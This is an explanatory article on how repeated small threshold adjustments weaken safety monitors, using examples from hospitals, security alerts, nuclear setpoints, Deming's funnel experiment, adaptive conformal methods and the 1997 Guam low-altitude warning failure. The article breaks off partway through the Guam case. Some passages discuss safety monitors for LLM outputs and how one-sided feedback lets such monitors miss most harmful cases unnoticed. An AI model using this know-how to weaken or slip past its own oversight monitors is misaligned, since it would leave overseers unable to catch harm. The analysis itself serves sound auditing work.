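# How repeated small adjustments to safety thresholds add up, and how to audit them

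## What a monitoring threshold does and why people adjust it

An automated monitor checks a stream of measurements or events and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. Hospitals use monitors to track patients' heart rate and blood oxygen, banks use them to check payments, air traffic controllers use them to spot aircraft flying too low, and AI companies use them to catch dangerous requests to a chatbot. Most monitors compare a number with a threshold, the value at which they raise an alarm or block something. The people who run a monitor rarely keep its original settings, and they usually change them to reduce false alarms. Each change can look reasonable, but together the changes can make the monitor perform much worse than anyone believes.

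### From a score to an alarm

Sometimes the number is a physical measurement, such as altitude. In other monitors, a model calculates a score from many facts about a case. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. While the LLM writes, a second model estimates at each step how likely it is that the text so far is safe. The alarm goes off the first time that estimate falls below the threshold, and it can stop the text, call in a stronger checker or bring in a human reviewer. The example that follows uses the same logic, but its score measures danger, so the alarm goes off when the score rises above the threshold.

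A monitor can raise an alarm on something harmless, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or fail to raise one on something harmful, which is a miss (or false negative).

Suppose that harmless cases get scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful cases follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2.5. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly, and moving the threshold to reduce either false alarms or missed harmful cases increases the other. At a threshold of 1.5, about 6.7% of harmless cases raise an alarm and the monitor misses 15.9% of harmful ones. If the threshold is lowered to 1.0, the monitor misses only 6.7% of harmful cases, but 15.9% of harmless ones raise an alarm.

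Reducing both false alarms and missed unsafe outputs requires a better score. Schirmer and colleagues compared scores on mathematical reasoning, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. A score based on the LLM's own confidence in its words, which takes less compute, caught around half.

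Choosing a threshold requires calibrating the monitor, which means measuring its error rates at different settings. Schirmer and colleagues try many thresholds on a calibration set of cases whose true status is known. They keep the most sensitive threshold whose false-alarm rate stays under a target, after a small correction for sample size. With 99 safe cases and a target of 5%, for instance, the correction allows at most four false alarms. The resulting error-rate guarantee depends on the cases in use resembling those in the calibration set. If the traffic changes afterwards, or somebody alters the monitor, it may no longer hold. Miscalibration is a gap between a monitor's believed and actual error rates or risk.

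Where the number is a physical quantity, engineers also leave a safety margin between the threshold and the point where they expect harm to begin. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) covers the settings ("setpoints") at which a reactor's protective systems act. Where a plant has a safety limit on some quantity, federal rules require a setting at which automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds that limit. The setting has to be short of the limit because instruments are inexact and their readings drift between calibrations. The industry standard that the Commission endorses calls for an allowance that covers an instrument's random error with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. A margin like this allows for measurement error, though it can look like slack to somebody who wants fewer alarms.

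### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

The error rates above don't account for the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. If one case in 1,000 is harmful in the running example, then 100,000 cases include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. At the threshold of 1.5, the monitor catches 84 of the harmful cases and raises false alarms on 6.7% of the harmless ones, or about 6,670. Reviewers therefore face roughly 6,760 alarms, of which 84 are true, or about 1.2% (one in 80).

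The general formula is Bayes' rule, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out for surveillance systems. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are true = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. People can easily confuse f, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. Here f is 6.7%, but nearly 99% of alarms are false. Published evaluations do not always include the second figure. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that major validation studies of pretrial risk scores, which courts use when deciding on detention, typically report how well a score ranks people overall but rarely report how many of the people flagged at the threshold in use are true positives.

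A higher threshold raises the share of alarms that are true. But as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* notes, stricter criteria also miss more of the true targets, so a calculation that holds the miss rate fixed overstates the benefit. In the running example, the threshold would have to rise to about 3.7 for half of all alarms to be true, and the monitor would then miss about 88% of harmful cases.

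Real monitoring can be more lopsided than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. The researchers separate these from false positives, but they are false alarms by the definition used here because the activity was harmless. Yet 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. The exact figures won't carry over to a bank or an insurer, since they come from one centre with an unusually open network, but they show that a monitor can raise many alarms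 and still miss attacks.

### What the alarms do to staff

People who hear too many alarms that require no action begin to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is usually called alarm fatigue. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier hospitals had one every 30 seconds on average. About 340,000 of the alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, for example because an electrode had come loose.

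The researchers then compared the number of alarms in an hour with the time staff took to confirm one. For less severe clinical alarms, the median time grew by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms per hour. For the most severe, it grew by one second for every 128. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If the relation holds across that range, the increase would add nearly a minute to the delay for a less severe alarm and about two seconds for one of the most severe. Staff seem to have prioritized the most severe alarms. However, this is only a correlation, and hours with many alarms are also hours when many patients are sick and few staff are free. The researchers also could not establish what share of the alarms was true.

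Pressure to adjust the monitor is therefore legitimate. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the 6,760 alarms in the running example take more than 1,100 hours to check and reveal 84 harmful cases. Staff can't spend those hours on other work. Adjustment can also make a monitor more accurate. Staff in the Swedish hospitals said that alarm thresholds should be set for each patient but rarely were. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work in which active threshold adjustment, together with better skin preparation under the electrodes, cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%.

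False alarms create more pressure to adjust the threshold than misses do. A reviewer sees a false alarm the same day, but a miss triggers no alert and may be discovered months later or never. In the running example, reviewers see all 6,670 false alarms and none of the 16 misses, so nearly all the complaints they can make are arguments for a less sensitive monitor.

### The forms an adjustment takes

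*From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, lists several things that affect how many alarms a device produces, including the thresholds, how long a reading must persist before it triggers an alarm, and the filtering of faulty signals. People can adjust each of these, and most of the changes leave the official threshold unchanged.

The plainest adjustment is to **move the threshold** itself. Anyone who looks up the setting can see that it has changed.

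People can also **cap the number of alarms**, so that reviewers get only as many as they have time for, highest scores first. The cap then determines the threshold. In the running example, a cap of 2,000 alarms per 100,000 cases has the same effect as a threshold of about 2.07, and the monitor misses a third of the harmful cases. If traffic doubles and the cap stays at 2,000, the miss rate rises to about 44%, even though nobody has changed a setting. A cap is useful for comparing monitors at equal workload. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* does this with an "alarm budget" per bed per day. But a permanent cap makes the miss rate depend on staffing.

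Another way is to **exclude an area or group**, so that the monitor no longer raises alarms there. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, study this in a public collection of rules for detecting computer attacks. One rule raised an alarm whenever someone deleted or disabled certain important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender software kept setting it off, because they remove such tasks and add them back, so a maintainer added an exception for machine accounts, as opposed to people's accounts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran defend such decisions individually, because the maintainer can rarely remove the source of the noise, a more precise rule is hard to write and often impossible, and deleting the rule gives up all its protection. How much an exclusion weakens the monitor depends on whether harm can get into the excluded area. If someone excludes a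 tenth of all cases in the running example, and the harmful cases are spread evenly, false alarms fall from 6.7% to 6.0% of harmless cases and misses rise from 15.9% to 24.3%. Moving the threshold to get the same reduction in false alarms would have raised misses only to about 17%. An exclusion is worthwhile only if the excluded group really is noisier or safer than the rest, and an attacker who learns of it may be able to join the group.

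Staff also **mute repeats**, which filters alarms that have already gone off. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, distinguish filtering existing alerts from tuning the detector that generates them. Muting can be sensible. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that prescribers grew more likely to override a warning with each additional one. It suggests suppressing the warning automatically for patients who have tolerated such a prescription before, or letting prescribers "snooze" it for a year. Muting can also go further than intended. Lloyd's Register (LR), a ship-classification body that also sells advice on alarms, watched one cruise ship leave port while the officer on watch silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms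 as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. According to LR's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), an alarm that was silenced but never acknowledged would not sound again, so silencing it amounted to switching it off.

Engineers may instead **correct the score before the monitor compares it with the threshold**, for example by filtering out faulty readings or subtracting an error they think the score contains. This improves the monitor if the error is real. Otherwise, subtracting 0.3 from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.3, but the documented threshold is still 1.5.

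Finally, they can **retrain the scoring model**. Like filtering out faulty readings, retraining can move the two curves further apart, which reduces both false alarms and misses. But a score of 1.5 from the new model may not indicate the same danger as a 1.5 from the old one, so the threshold needs to be recalibrated even if nobody has changed it.

### Official and unofficial margins, planned and ad hoc changes

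Because so many adjustments bypass the recorded setting, the threshold in force can differ from the one last formally justified. When the difference comes from corrections that nobody has summed, it is an unofficial margin, which, unlike a safety margin, has no calculation behind it. For example, if the approved threshold is 1.5 and the monitor now behaves as though it were 1.8, the unofficial margin is 0.3, and there may be no written justification for 1.8.

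American nuclear plants found a similar gap when they set up formal programs to evaluate their setpoints. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the plants discovered conflicts between the settings in their calibration procedures and the results of the engineering calculations, which it attributes partly to errors in the criteria for testing instruments. The setting in use can therefore differ from the justified one even in a heavily regulated industry, though this case doesn't show that a series of corrections caused the difference.

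Threshold changes can be planned or ad hoc. A planned change follows a method fixed in advance. For instance, the Commission can approve a "setpoint control program", which lets a plant revise its settings without a new license amendment each time, provided it uses the approved way of calculating them. An ad hoc adjustment solves an immediate problem outside any such plan. For example, *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that observers saw nurses set alarm thresholds to very high or low numbers, or turn the alarm off, to reduce the beeping.

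An ad hoc adjustment can become official if someone later tests it and approves the new setting. Writing down a reason does not make an adjustment planned. The maintainer who silenced the Defender upgrades explained why in a comment in the rule, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider the reasoning sound. But neither the rule nor its collection records any condition for reconsidering the exception, so it is permanent by default.

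## The funnel experiment and the arithmetic of repeated corrections

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to manufacturers, used a marble and a funnel to show that correcting each random error in a process makes the results more erratic, even though each correction seems safe. Corrections to a monitor also tend to go in the same direction. This does more damage than the added variation, and the funnel experiment leaves it out.

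### Four rules for aiming a funnel

The experimenter holds a funnel over a target on a sheet of paper, drops a marble through it and marks where the marble stops. The marble rolls slightly differently each time, so it rarely stops exactly on the target. The experimenter may move the funnel before the next drop. The Deming Institute says that Deming devised the experiment, but Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics* says that Deming credited Lloyd S. Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation.

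Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, sets out four rules for moving the funnel:

1. Leave it over the target.
2. Move it from its current position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction.
3. Start again from the target, and move it by the size of the last error in the opposite direction.
4. Put it over the spot where the last marble stopped.

A little algebra gives the effect of each rule. The target is at position 0 on a line, and eₙ is the random error on drop n. The errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance s². Marble n stops at the funnel's position plus eₙ.

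Under rule 1 the funnel stays at 0, so the marble stops at eₙ and the variance is s².

Under rule 2, suppose the funnel is at position p. The marble stops at p + eₙ, so the experimenter moves the funnel back by p + eₙ. This leaves the funnel at −eₙ, off target by the size of the last random error. The next marble stops at eₙ₊₁ − eₙ. The variance of a difference between independent errors is the sum of their variances, so the variance of the stopping position is 2s². Its standard deviation is √2 s, about 41% larger than s.

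Rule 3 moves the funnel to −zₙ, where zₙ is the last stopping point, so the next marble stops at eₙ₊₁ − zₙ. Each stopping point contains all the earlier errors plus a new one. The variance therefore grows by s² with every drop, to n·s² at drop n, and the marbles swing from side to side, further and further out.

Under rule 4 the next marble stops at zₙ + eₙ₊₁. The variance is again n·s², but the marbles wander in a random walk instead of swinging.

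*The Funnel Experiment*, a University of Alberta teaching page, reproduces a table in which Deming applied the same 15 random errors to all four rules. The last column below gives the average squared distance from the target in his results.

| Rule | Where marble n stops | Variance at drop n | Average squared distance, 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eₙ | s² | 7.6 |
| 2 | eₙ − eₙ₋₁ | 2s² | 20.7 |
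| 3 | eₙ − eₙ₋₁ + eₙ₋₂ − … | n·s² | 84.7 |
| 4 | eₙ + eₙ₋₁ + eₙ₋₂ + … | n·s² | 17.8 |

Fifteen drops is a short run, and rule 4 did slightly better than rule 2 by luck. Even so, from the fourth drop on, every marble under rule 4 stopped on the same side of the target.

Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, repeat an earlier finding that rule 3 spreads the marbles about three times as widely as rule 4. The two variances are equal when measured from the target. The factor of three appears when variance is measured around the average stopping point, because rule 4 produces a random walk, in which the marbles stay fairly close to one another as they move away from the target. Someone who checks only whether recent results are consistent with each other can easily miss this drift.

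### From the funnel to a threshold

Deming called these corrections tampering, meaning reacting to random variation as if it had a specific cause. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a conference room thermostat. Someone comes in, feels hot and turns it down, then someone else arrives during the cool part of the cycle and turns it up. By the end of the day, the temperature has varied more than it would have if nobody had touched the thermostat.

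The same can happen to the monitor in the running example. Suppose it checks 1,000 harmless cases a week at a threshold of 1.5. It averages about 67 false alarms a week, with a standard deviation of about 8 from chance alone. One week it raises 80. A supervisor works out which threshold would have kept the number at 67 and raises the setting by 0.1. The cases themselves hadn't changed, so the monitor will now average 55 false alarms a week and miss 18.4% of harmful cases instead of 15.9%. If the supervisor lowers the threshold just as readily after a quiet week, the result resembles rule 2, with a setting that jumps around but doesn't drift.

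People make this mistake readily. Olsen has a student fire a toy dart gun at a line on the blackboard and asks the class where to aim next. At least some of them tell the student to aim left if the first dart went right. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes three students who launched balls from a small catapult, first without touching the settings and then adjusting them to hit a target 80 inches away. The spread, measured as the distance between the limits within which nearly all launches should fall, was 11.1 inches when they left the settings alone and 28.1 inches when they adjusted them. This measure uses the differences between successive launches, so rule 2 would have widened it by about 73%. The students, who could change several settings at once, did considerably worse. Later they held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, and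 the spread fell to 8.9 inches. This was one team in one classroom. The improvement came from reducing the random error itself, much as a better score reduces it for a monitor.

A team can also follow Rule 4, by tuning each version of a monitor to match the previous one. Georgantzas and Orsini compare the rule to new employees who each train the next one, and to engineers who redraw a building's blueprints from the last set instead of from the building. If each retuning adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the threshold, the standard deviation after 25 retunings is 0.5, because the variances add up. In the running example, an error of 0.5 means missing either 6.7% or 30.9% of harmful cases, depending on the direction of the error. If the team had matched every version to the same baseline (the last fully tested and approved version), the standard deviation would still be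 0.1.

### Small steps in one direction

Errors in the funnel experiment are equally likely to fall on either side of the target. Threshold corrections are usually more likely to go one way than the other, because staff complain mostly about false alarms. Suppose the operators in the running example raise the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 in five steps of 0.1. The table gives the results per 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

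| Threshold | False alarms | Harmful cases missed | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,670 | 15.9 | |
| 1.6 | 5,470 | 18.4 | 470 |
| 1.7 | 4,450 | 21.2 | 370 |
| 1.8 | 3,590 | 24.2 | 290 |
| 1.9 | 2,870 | 27.4 | 220 |
| 2.0 | 2,270 | 30.9 | 170 |

Each step adds between 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points to the miss rate, and together they nearly double it. A company that approves any change that adds less than 5 points would approve all five steps, but it would reject the same total change made at once. Testing each step on new cases may not help much either. With 100 harmful cases in the test, chance alone moves the measured miss rate by about 3.7 points, more than any single step.

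The trade-off also worsens with each step. The first step avoids 470 false alarms for each additional harmful case missed, and the last avoids 170. Operators who were right to accept the first step might have refused the last if they had compared the two, but reviewers who look at one change at a time have no reason to make that comparison.

Steps in one direction accumulate much faster than random ones. Five steps of 0.1, each equally likely to go up or down, typically leave the threshold about 0.22 from where it started, compared with 0.5 if they all go up. After 25 steps the distances are 0.5 and 2.5, and a threshold of 4.0 misses 93% of harmful cases. This can happen without any step being a mistake, as long as the operators keep treating the latest setting as the starting point, so that nobody adds up the unofficial margin.

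### When false alarms are visible and misses are not

A team that is willing to move the threshold both ways can still end up far from where it began. Suppose the operators raise the threshold by a small amount u after every false alarm and lower it by d after every miss they discover. They discover a share q of all misses. On average, the threshold stops moving when

u(1 − b)f = d·b·q·m

As before, b is the base rate, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers f and raises m, so the two sides are equal at only one threshold.

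If the steps are equal, 0.1% of cases are harmful and every miss is discovered, that point is a threshold of about 3.2. The monitor then misses about 75% of harmful cases. Per 100,000 cases, it misses 75 harmful ones and raises 75 false alarms. The two counts match because equal steps give a miss and a false alarm the same weight.

If the operators discover only 1% of misses, the balance point is about 4.3 and the monitor misses about 96% of harmful cases. It would still look excellent to the operators. In 100,000 cases it raises about five alarms, of which four are true, compared with one in 80 at the original threshold. Over the same cases, the operators learn of roughly one miss and remain unaware of the other 95.

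The threshold would stay at 1.5 only if each discovered miss lowered it by 420 times as much as a false alarm raises it, even if every miss were discovered. If 1% were, the ratio would have to be about 42,000. People who respond to complaints one by one are unlikely to give misses that much more weight than false alarms.

The threshold moves toward the balance point but may take a very long time to reach it. With steps of 0.001 and 1% of misses discovered, the threshold would pass 2.0 after about 13,000 cases and 3.0 after about 240,000. It would then rise much more slowly, because few false alarms would be left to prompt further increases. But at 3.0 the monitor already misses 69% of harmful cases.

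In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) prove a related result for rules that adjust a threshold automatically after each reported success or error, when some of the reports are wrong. They limit how far the actual error rate can stray from its target, and the limit depends partly on the difference between the number of errors recorded as successes and the number of successes recorded as errors. If the two numbers are equal, their effects on the threshold cancel. Otherwise, they push it in one direction. An undiscovered miss is always an error recorded as a success, so undiscovered misses all push the threshold toward less caution. When the researchers reversed reports at random in an image-recognition test, the system became too cautious instead. Its target error rate was 10%, so it had about nine successes for every error, and random reversals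 created many more false reports of error than of success.

### Caution on top of caution

Corrections can also accumulate on the cautious side. Suppose engineers set a gas leak alarm by multiplying three uncertain quantities: how much gas escapes, how much of it reaches people, and how strongly it affects them. A different specialist estimates each quantity and picks a value that has a 95% chance of being high enough. If the quantities are independent, the product of those values will usually have a greater than 95% chance of being high enough.

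Assume that the three quantities are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, and that these curves have the same standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, so the estimate is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above the middle. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ = 1.732σ, because high values of one quantity often coincide with low values of another. The estimate is therefore 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that it is too low is about 0.2%, although everyone believes it is 5%. If σ is 0.5, the estimate is 2.8 times the real 95th percentile.

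An alarm based on this estimate goes off far too easily, and staff will be right to say so. The problem arises when the specialists respond separately. If one of them switches to a middle value (the median), the product drops to the 97th percentile, which is still more cautious than anyone intended. If a second does the same, it drops to the 83rd, and a third brings it down to the 50th, where the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The first specialist was right that the other two numbers contained enough caution, but the others may have made the same argument without knowing that a colleague had already removed some of it.

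The calculation assumes that the three quantities are independent. If they all rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product, and there's no excess caution to remove.

### When a process does need correcting

The funnel experiment assumes that the process is stable and that only the marble's random roll causes errors. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objected that these conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries (oil refining, for example), which had used active control with excellent results for decades. A monitor's environment isn't stable either, because customers change their habits and attackers change their methods.

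The algebra supports the objection. Suppose the target moves between drops by a small random amount with variance w². If the experimenter leaves the funnel alone, these movements accumulate, and after n of them the variance is s² + n·w². Rule 2 keeps it at 2s² + w², however long the experiment lasts. If w is a tenth of s, leaving the funnel alone is better for about the first 100 drops and worse after that.

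When the target moves in this way, correcting only a tenth of each error works better than correcting all of it or none of it, and the variance settles at about 1.11s². When the target doesn't move, which is the case where Deming was right, the variance settles at about 1.05s², only about 5% more than with no correction. His warning is sound for large corrections to single results, but it doesn't follow that people should leave a monitor alone.

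Another option, which Singer and Ben-Gal attribute to Box and Kramer, is to adjust only after a statistical signal that the process has changed. That signal needs its own threshold. Shraim recalls that Walter Shewhart, the engineer who invented the control chart, identified two mistakes: reacting to random variation as if it had a specific cause, and failing to react when a specific cause exists. Making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely, as with false alarms and misses.

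### Correction rules with a guarantee

Some automatic rules correct a threshold indefinitely and come with a proof that the errors stay under control. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for models that give a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The aim is for the set to contain the true answer a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. After each round t the rule updates a working value αₜ, which determines how wide the next set will be:

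αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the working value by γ(1 − α), which makes the next set wider. A success raises it by γα, which makes the next set narrower. If α is 10%, an error moves the value nine times as far as a success does, so the steps cancel only if one round in ten is an error.

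The proof is short. If the working value falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next round can't be an error and the value goes back up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be an error and the value comes back down. The value therefore never gets more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. But its total movement is the sum of all the steps, and that sum can stay small only if the share of errors is close to α. After T rounds, the difference between the two is at most

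(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any data, however they change, but it describes the long run. With α and α₁ at 10% and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the maximum difference is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step adapts faster but makes the width of the sets fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tried the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90%. They show detailed results for four, chosen because a fixed setting clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive rule kept working. The adaptive rule also did well on the other stocks.

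In the running example, each harmful case would be a round and each miss an error, with a target error rate of 15.9%. A miss lowers the threshold and a caught case raises it slightly. If the operators eventually learn about every harmful case, the long-run miss rate will be 15.9% even if attackers change their methods. The rule doesn't limit false alarms, which could become unmanageable. It's also slow when harm is rare, since the system has to process about 10 million cases to see 10,000 harmful ones.

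The bigger problem is that the operators know only about the harmful cases the monitor caught and the few misses that surface later. If 1% of misses surface, the rule still meets its guarantee on the known harmful cases, 15.9% of which are misses, but the true miss rate is about 95%. Out of 100 harmful cases, the monitor catches five and misses 95. About one of those misses surfaces, so the operators see one miss among six known cases. The guarantee assumes complete feedback, so it doesn't limit the true miss rate when feedback is one-sided.

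Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) relax that assumption in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, which describes and extends a rule for systems that learn the outcome only some of the time. The rule divides the step by p, the chance of seeing an outcome, so an outcome with a one-in-ten chance of being seen counts ten times. They tested their version on locating devices indoors, with feedback on 50%, 30% or 10% of cases depending on the building, and the error rate converged on its 10% target. In the running example, counting each discovered miss 100 times would restore the true miss rate to 15.9%.

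This works only if the operators know p. If they believe that 10% of misses come to light when the real figure is 1%, they will count each discovered miss ten times and end up missing about 65% of harmful cases. The probability that a miss will surface through a complaint, lawsuit or accident is unknown, and it is much higher for some kinds of miss than for others.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a system that sees the true answer only if its prediction set contained it. Even this limited feedback shows after each round whether the system made an error. A monitor that misses something harmful usually gets no such feedback.

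*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a monitor's real situation. One of its examples is a safety monitor for large language models, in which a cheap detector handles some inputs and sends others to a human or a stronger model. In each round, the algorithm randomly chooses whether to make its own decision, with no feedback on whether it was right, or to request the true answer. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have performed on that case, so the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how each threshold performs, including those not in use. Over T rounds, the algorithm requests the answer in a share T^(−1/3) of them on average, which is about 2,150 of 100,000 cases, or 2.2%. The expected share of correct decisions falls short of the chosen target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

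This guarantee is weak for rare harm because it covers all cases together. In the running example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is still right in 99.9% of cases, and only about two of the 2,150 questions would concern a harmful case. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the monitor. Still, random checks solve the problem that complaints can't, because the operators know how likely each case was to be checked. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm (below-threshold sampling) works on the same principle, but the sample has to be large when harm is this rare.

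### Gradual acceptance in safety research

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though engineers knew that hot gas could damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any such damage. When engineers first found some after a flight, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and similar damage on later flights then seemed normal. During the Challenger launch, a seal failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, and she argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. The process resembles rule 4 of the funnel experiment, in which the last result becomes the new target, except that the errors at NASA went in one direction.

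Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Workers constantly try out small variations in how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Pressure to save money and effort gives this motion a direction, and work gradually migrates towards the boundary of what is safe. This is close to one-sided feedback, because workers notice the cost and effort every day but may not know where the boundary is until they have crossed it.

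Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The units involved had gradually replaced written procedures with habits that suited their own work, a process Snook calls practical drift, but each unit still expected the others to follow the procedures. The specialists in the gas-leak example make a similar mistake when each removes some caution and counts on the others to keep theirs.

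These accounts explain how sensible people can move a long way from a safe starting point. They are less useful for judging how often this happens, because Vaughan and Snook started from disasters and worked backwards. Many organisations have presumably relaxed their rules in similar ways without an accident, so nobody has had a reason to write books about them.

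## The low-altitude warning system at Guam, 1993 to 1997

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill while trying to land at Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, and 228 of the 254 people aboard died. The airport's radar had a system that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had set the system to ignore almost all the airspace around the island because controllers were getting too many false alarms. Staff had reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure, but it had been in force for two and a half years. It was a single large change that was carried over into a later version of the software, unlike the gradual drift in the running example.

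### How the warning system works

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system (MSAW) compares each aircraft's altitude with the lowest safe altitude at its position, using a terrain map made for that airport. If the aircraft is too low, or the system predicts it soon will be, the controller sees a warning on the radar screen and usually hears an alarm. The controller then has to warn the pilots.

The system grew out of a crash near Miami in December 1972. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Guam accident, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the Miami controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked the crew about their progress. They answered positively, and he knew the equipment sometimes showed wrong readings, so he concluded they were in no immediate danger. The FAA began adding automatic warnings to its radar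 software in 1977.

Aircraft have to fly low to land, so the system applies special rules inside a "capture box", a rectangle around the runway and the final approach. The version on Guam's airport radar could use an imaginary slope below the proper descent path as its threshold, raising an alarm when an aircraft fell below the slope or was about to. Technicians have to set this slope separately for each airport.

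They also choose how many low readings the system needs before it raises an alarm. At Dulles airport near Washington, it needed two readings below 500 feet, or three predictions of a reading that low. Requiring more than one filters out stray readings, but a Learjet that crashed short of the runway there in 1994, killing all 12 people aboard, produced only one low reading and no alarm.

Controllers call an alarm on a safe aircraft a nuisance alarm. The FAA could not give the NTSB a specific reason for the change at Guam beyond wanting to reduce these alarms, so their technical cause is uncertain. The terrain probably contributed, because an aircraft correctly flying the Korean Air crew's approach could pass over Nimitz Hill at 1,440 feet, less than 800 feet above the crash site. The settings and terrain map may also have been poor, since the FAA had ordered a new digital map for Guam by 1995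 and later reduced the alarms by adjusting the settings.

Staff elsewhere had used simpler ways to quiet the alarms. After a light aircraft crashed in Maryland in 1996, killing three people, an investigator visited the radar room where controllers had been handling the flight and found the only MSAW speaker covered with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape. The system had issued four warnings about the aircraft, but none of the controllers remembered seeing or hearing one.

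### How a temporary setting lasted

When the FAA installed the warning system at Guam in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles (about 100 km) of the radar. In March 1993, technicians prepared new settings that limited coverage to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which was 3.6% of the original area. An aircraft about to land was much closer to the radar than that, where the system would not raise an alarm however low the aircraft flew.

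The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-IIA MSAW Chronology* (1997) is a two-page exhibit that appears to be the FAA's own account. It says staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center reportedly agreed to use the ring until they found a better solution. Nobody documented the agreement. FAA rules allowed a facility to suspend the warnings temporarily but called for a brief written report. In answers to the NTSB's questions, the FAA (1997) said that turning the system off would have required a waiver, and that Guam never received one. The system was still officially operating because the technicians had changed the monitored area instead of switching it off.

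The FAA already knew that excluded areas could be dangerous. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City had struck power cables inside an area where the system was set not to issue alerts, also to reduce false alarms. The NTSB then asked the FAA to issue guidance on keeping such areas small, and the FAA had done so by October 1993. The Technical Center delivered the Guam software three months later anyway, and it went live in February 1995, nearly two years after technicians had prepared it as a temporary fix.

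The FAA then had several chances to notice the problem:

- **July 1995:** An evaluation of the Guam facility recorded that the warnings were suppressed. The evaluators classified this as "informational", because the FAA had no established policy on operating the system, so nobody had to correct it or follow it up. Their report also mentioned a notice to pilots, but investigators never found one.
- **July 1995:** The FAA also checked Guam as part of a national review that the NTSB had requested after the Dulles crash. By October it had verified that the capture boxes were properly aligned at all 190 sites. But a correctly aligned box gives no warning if it lies inside an excluded area.
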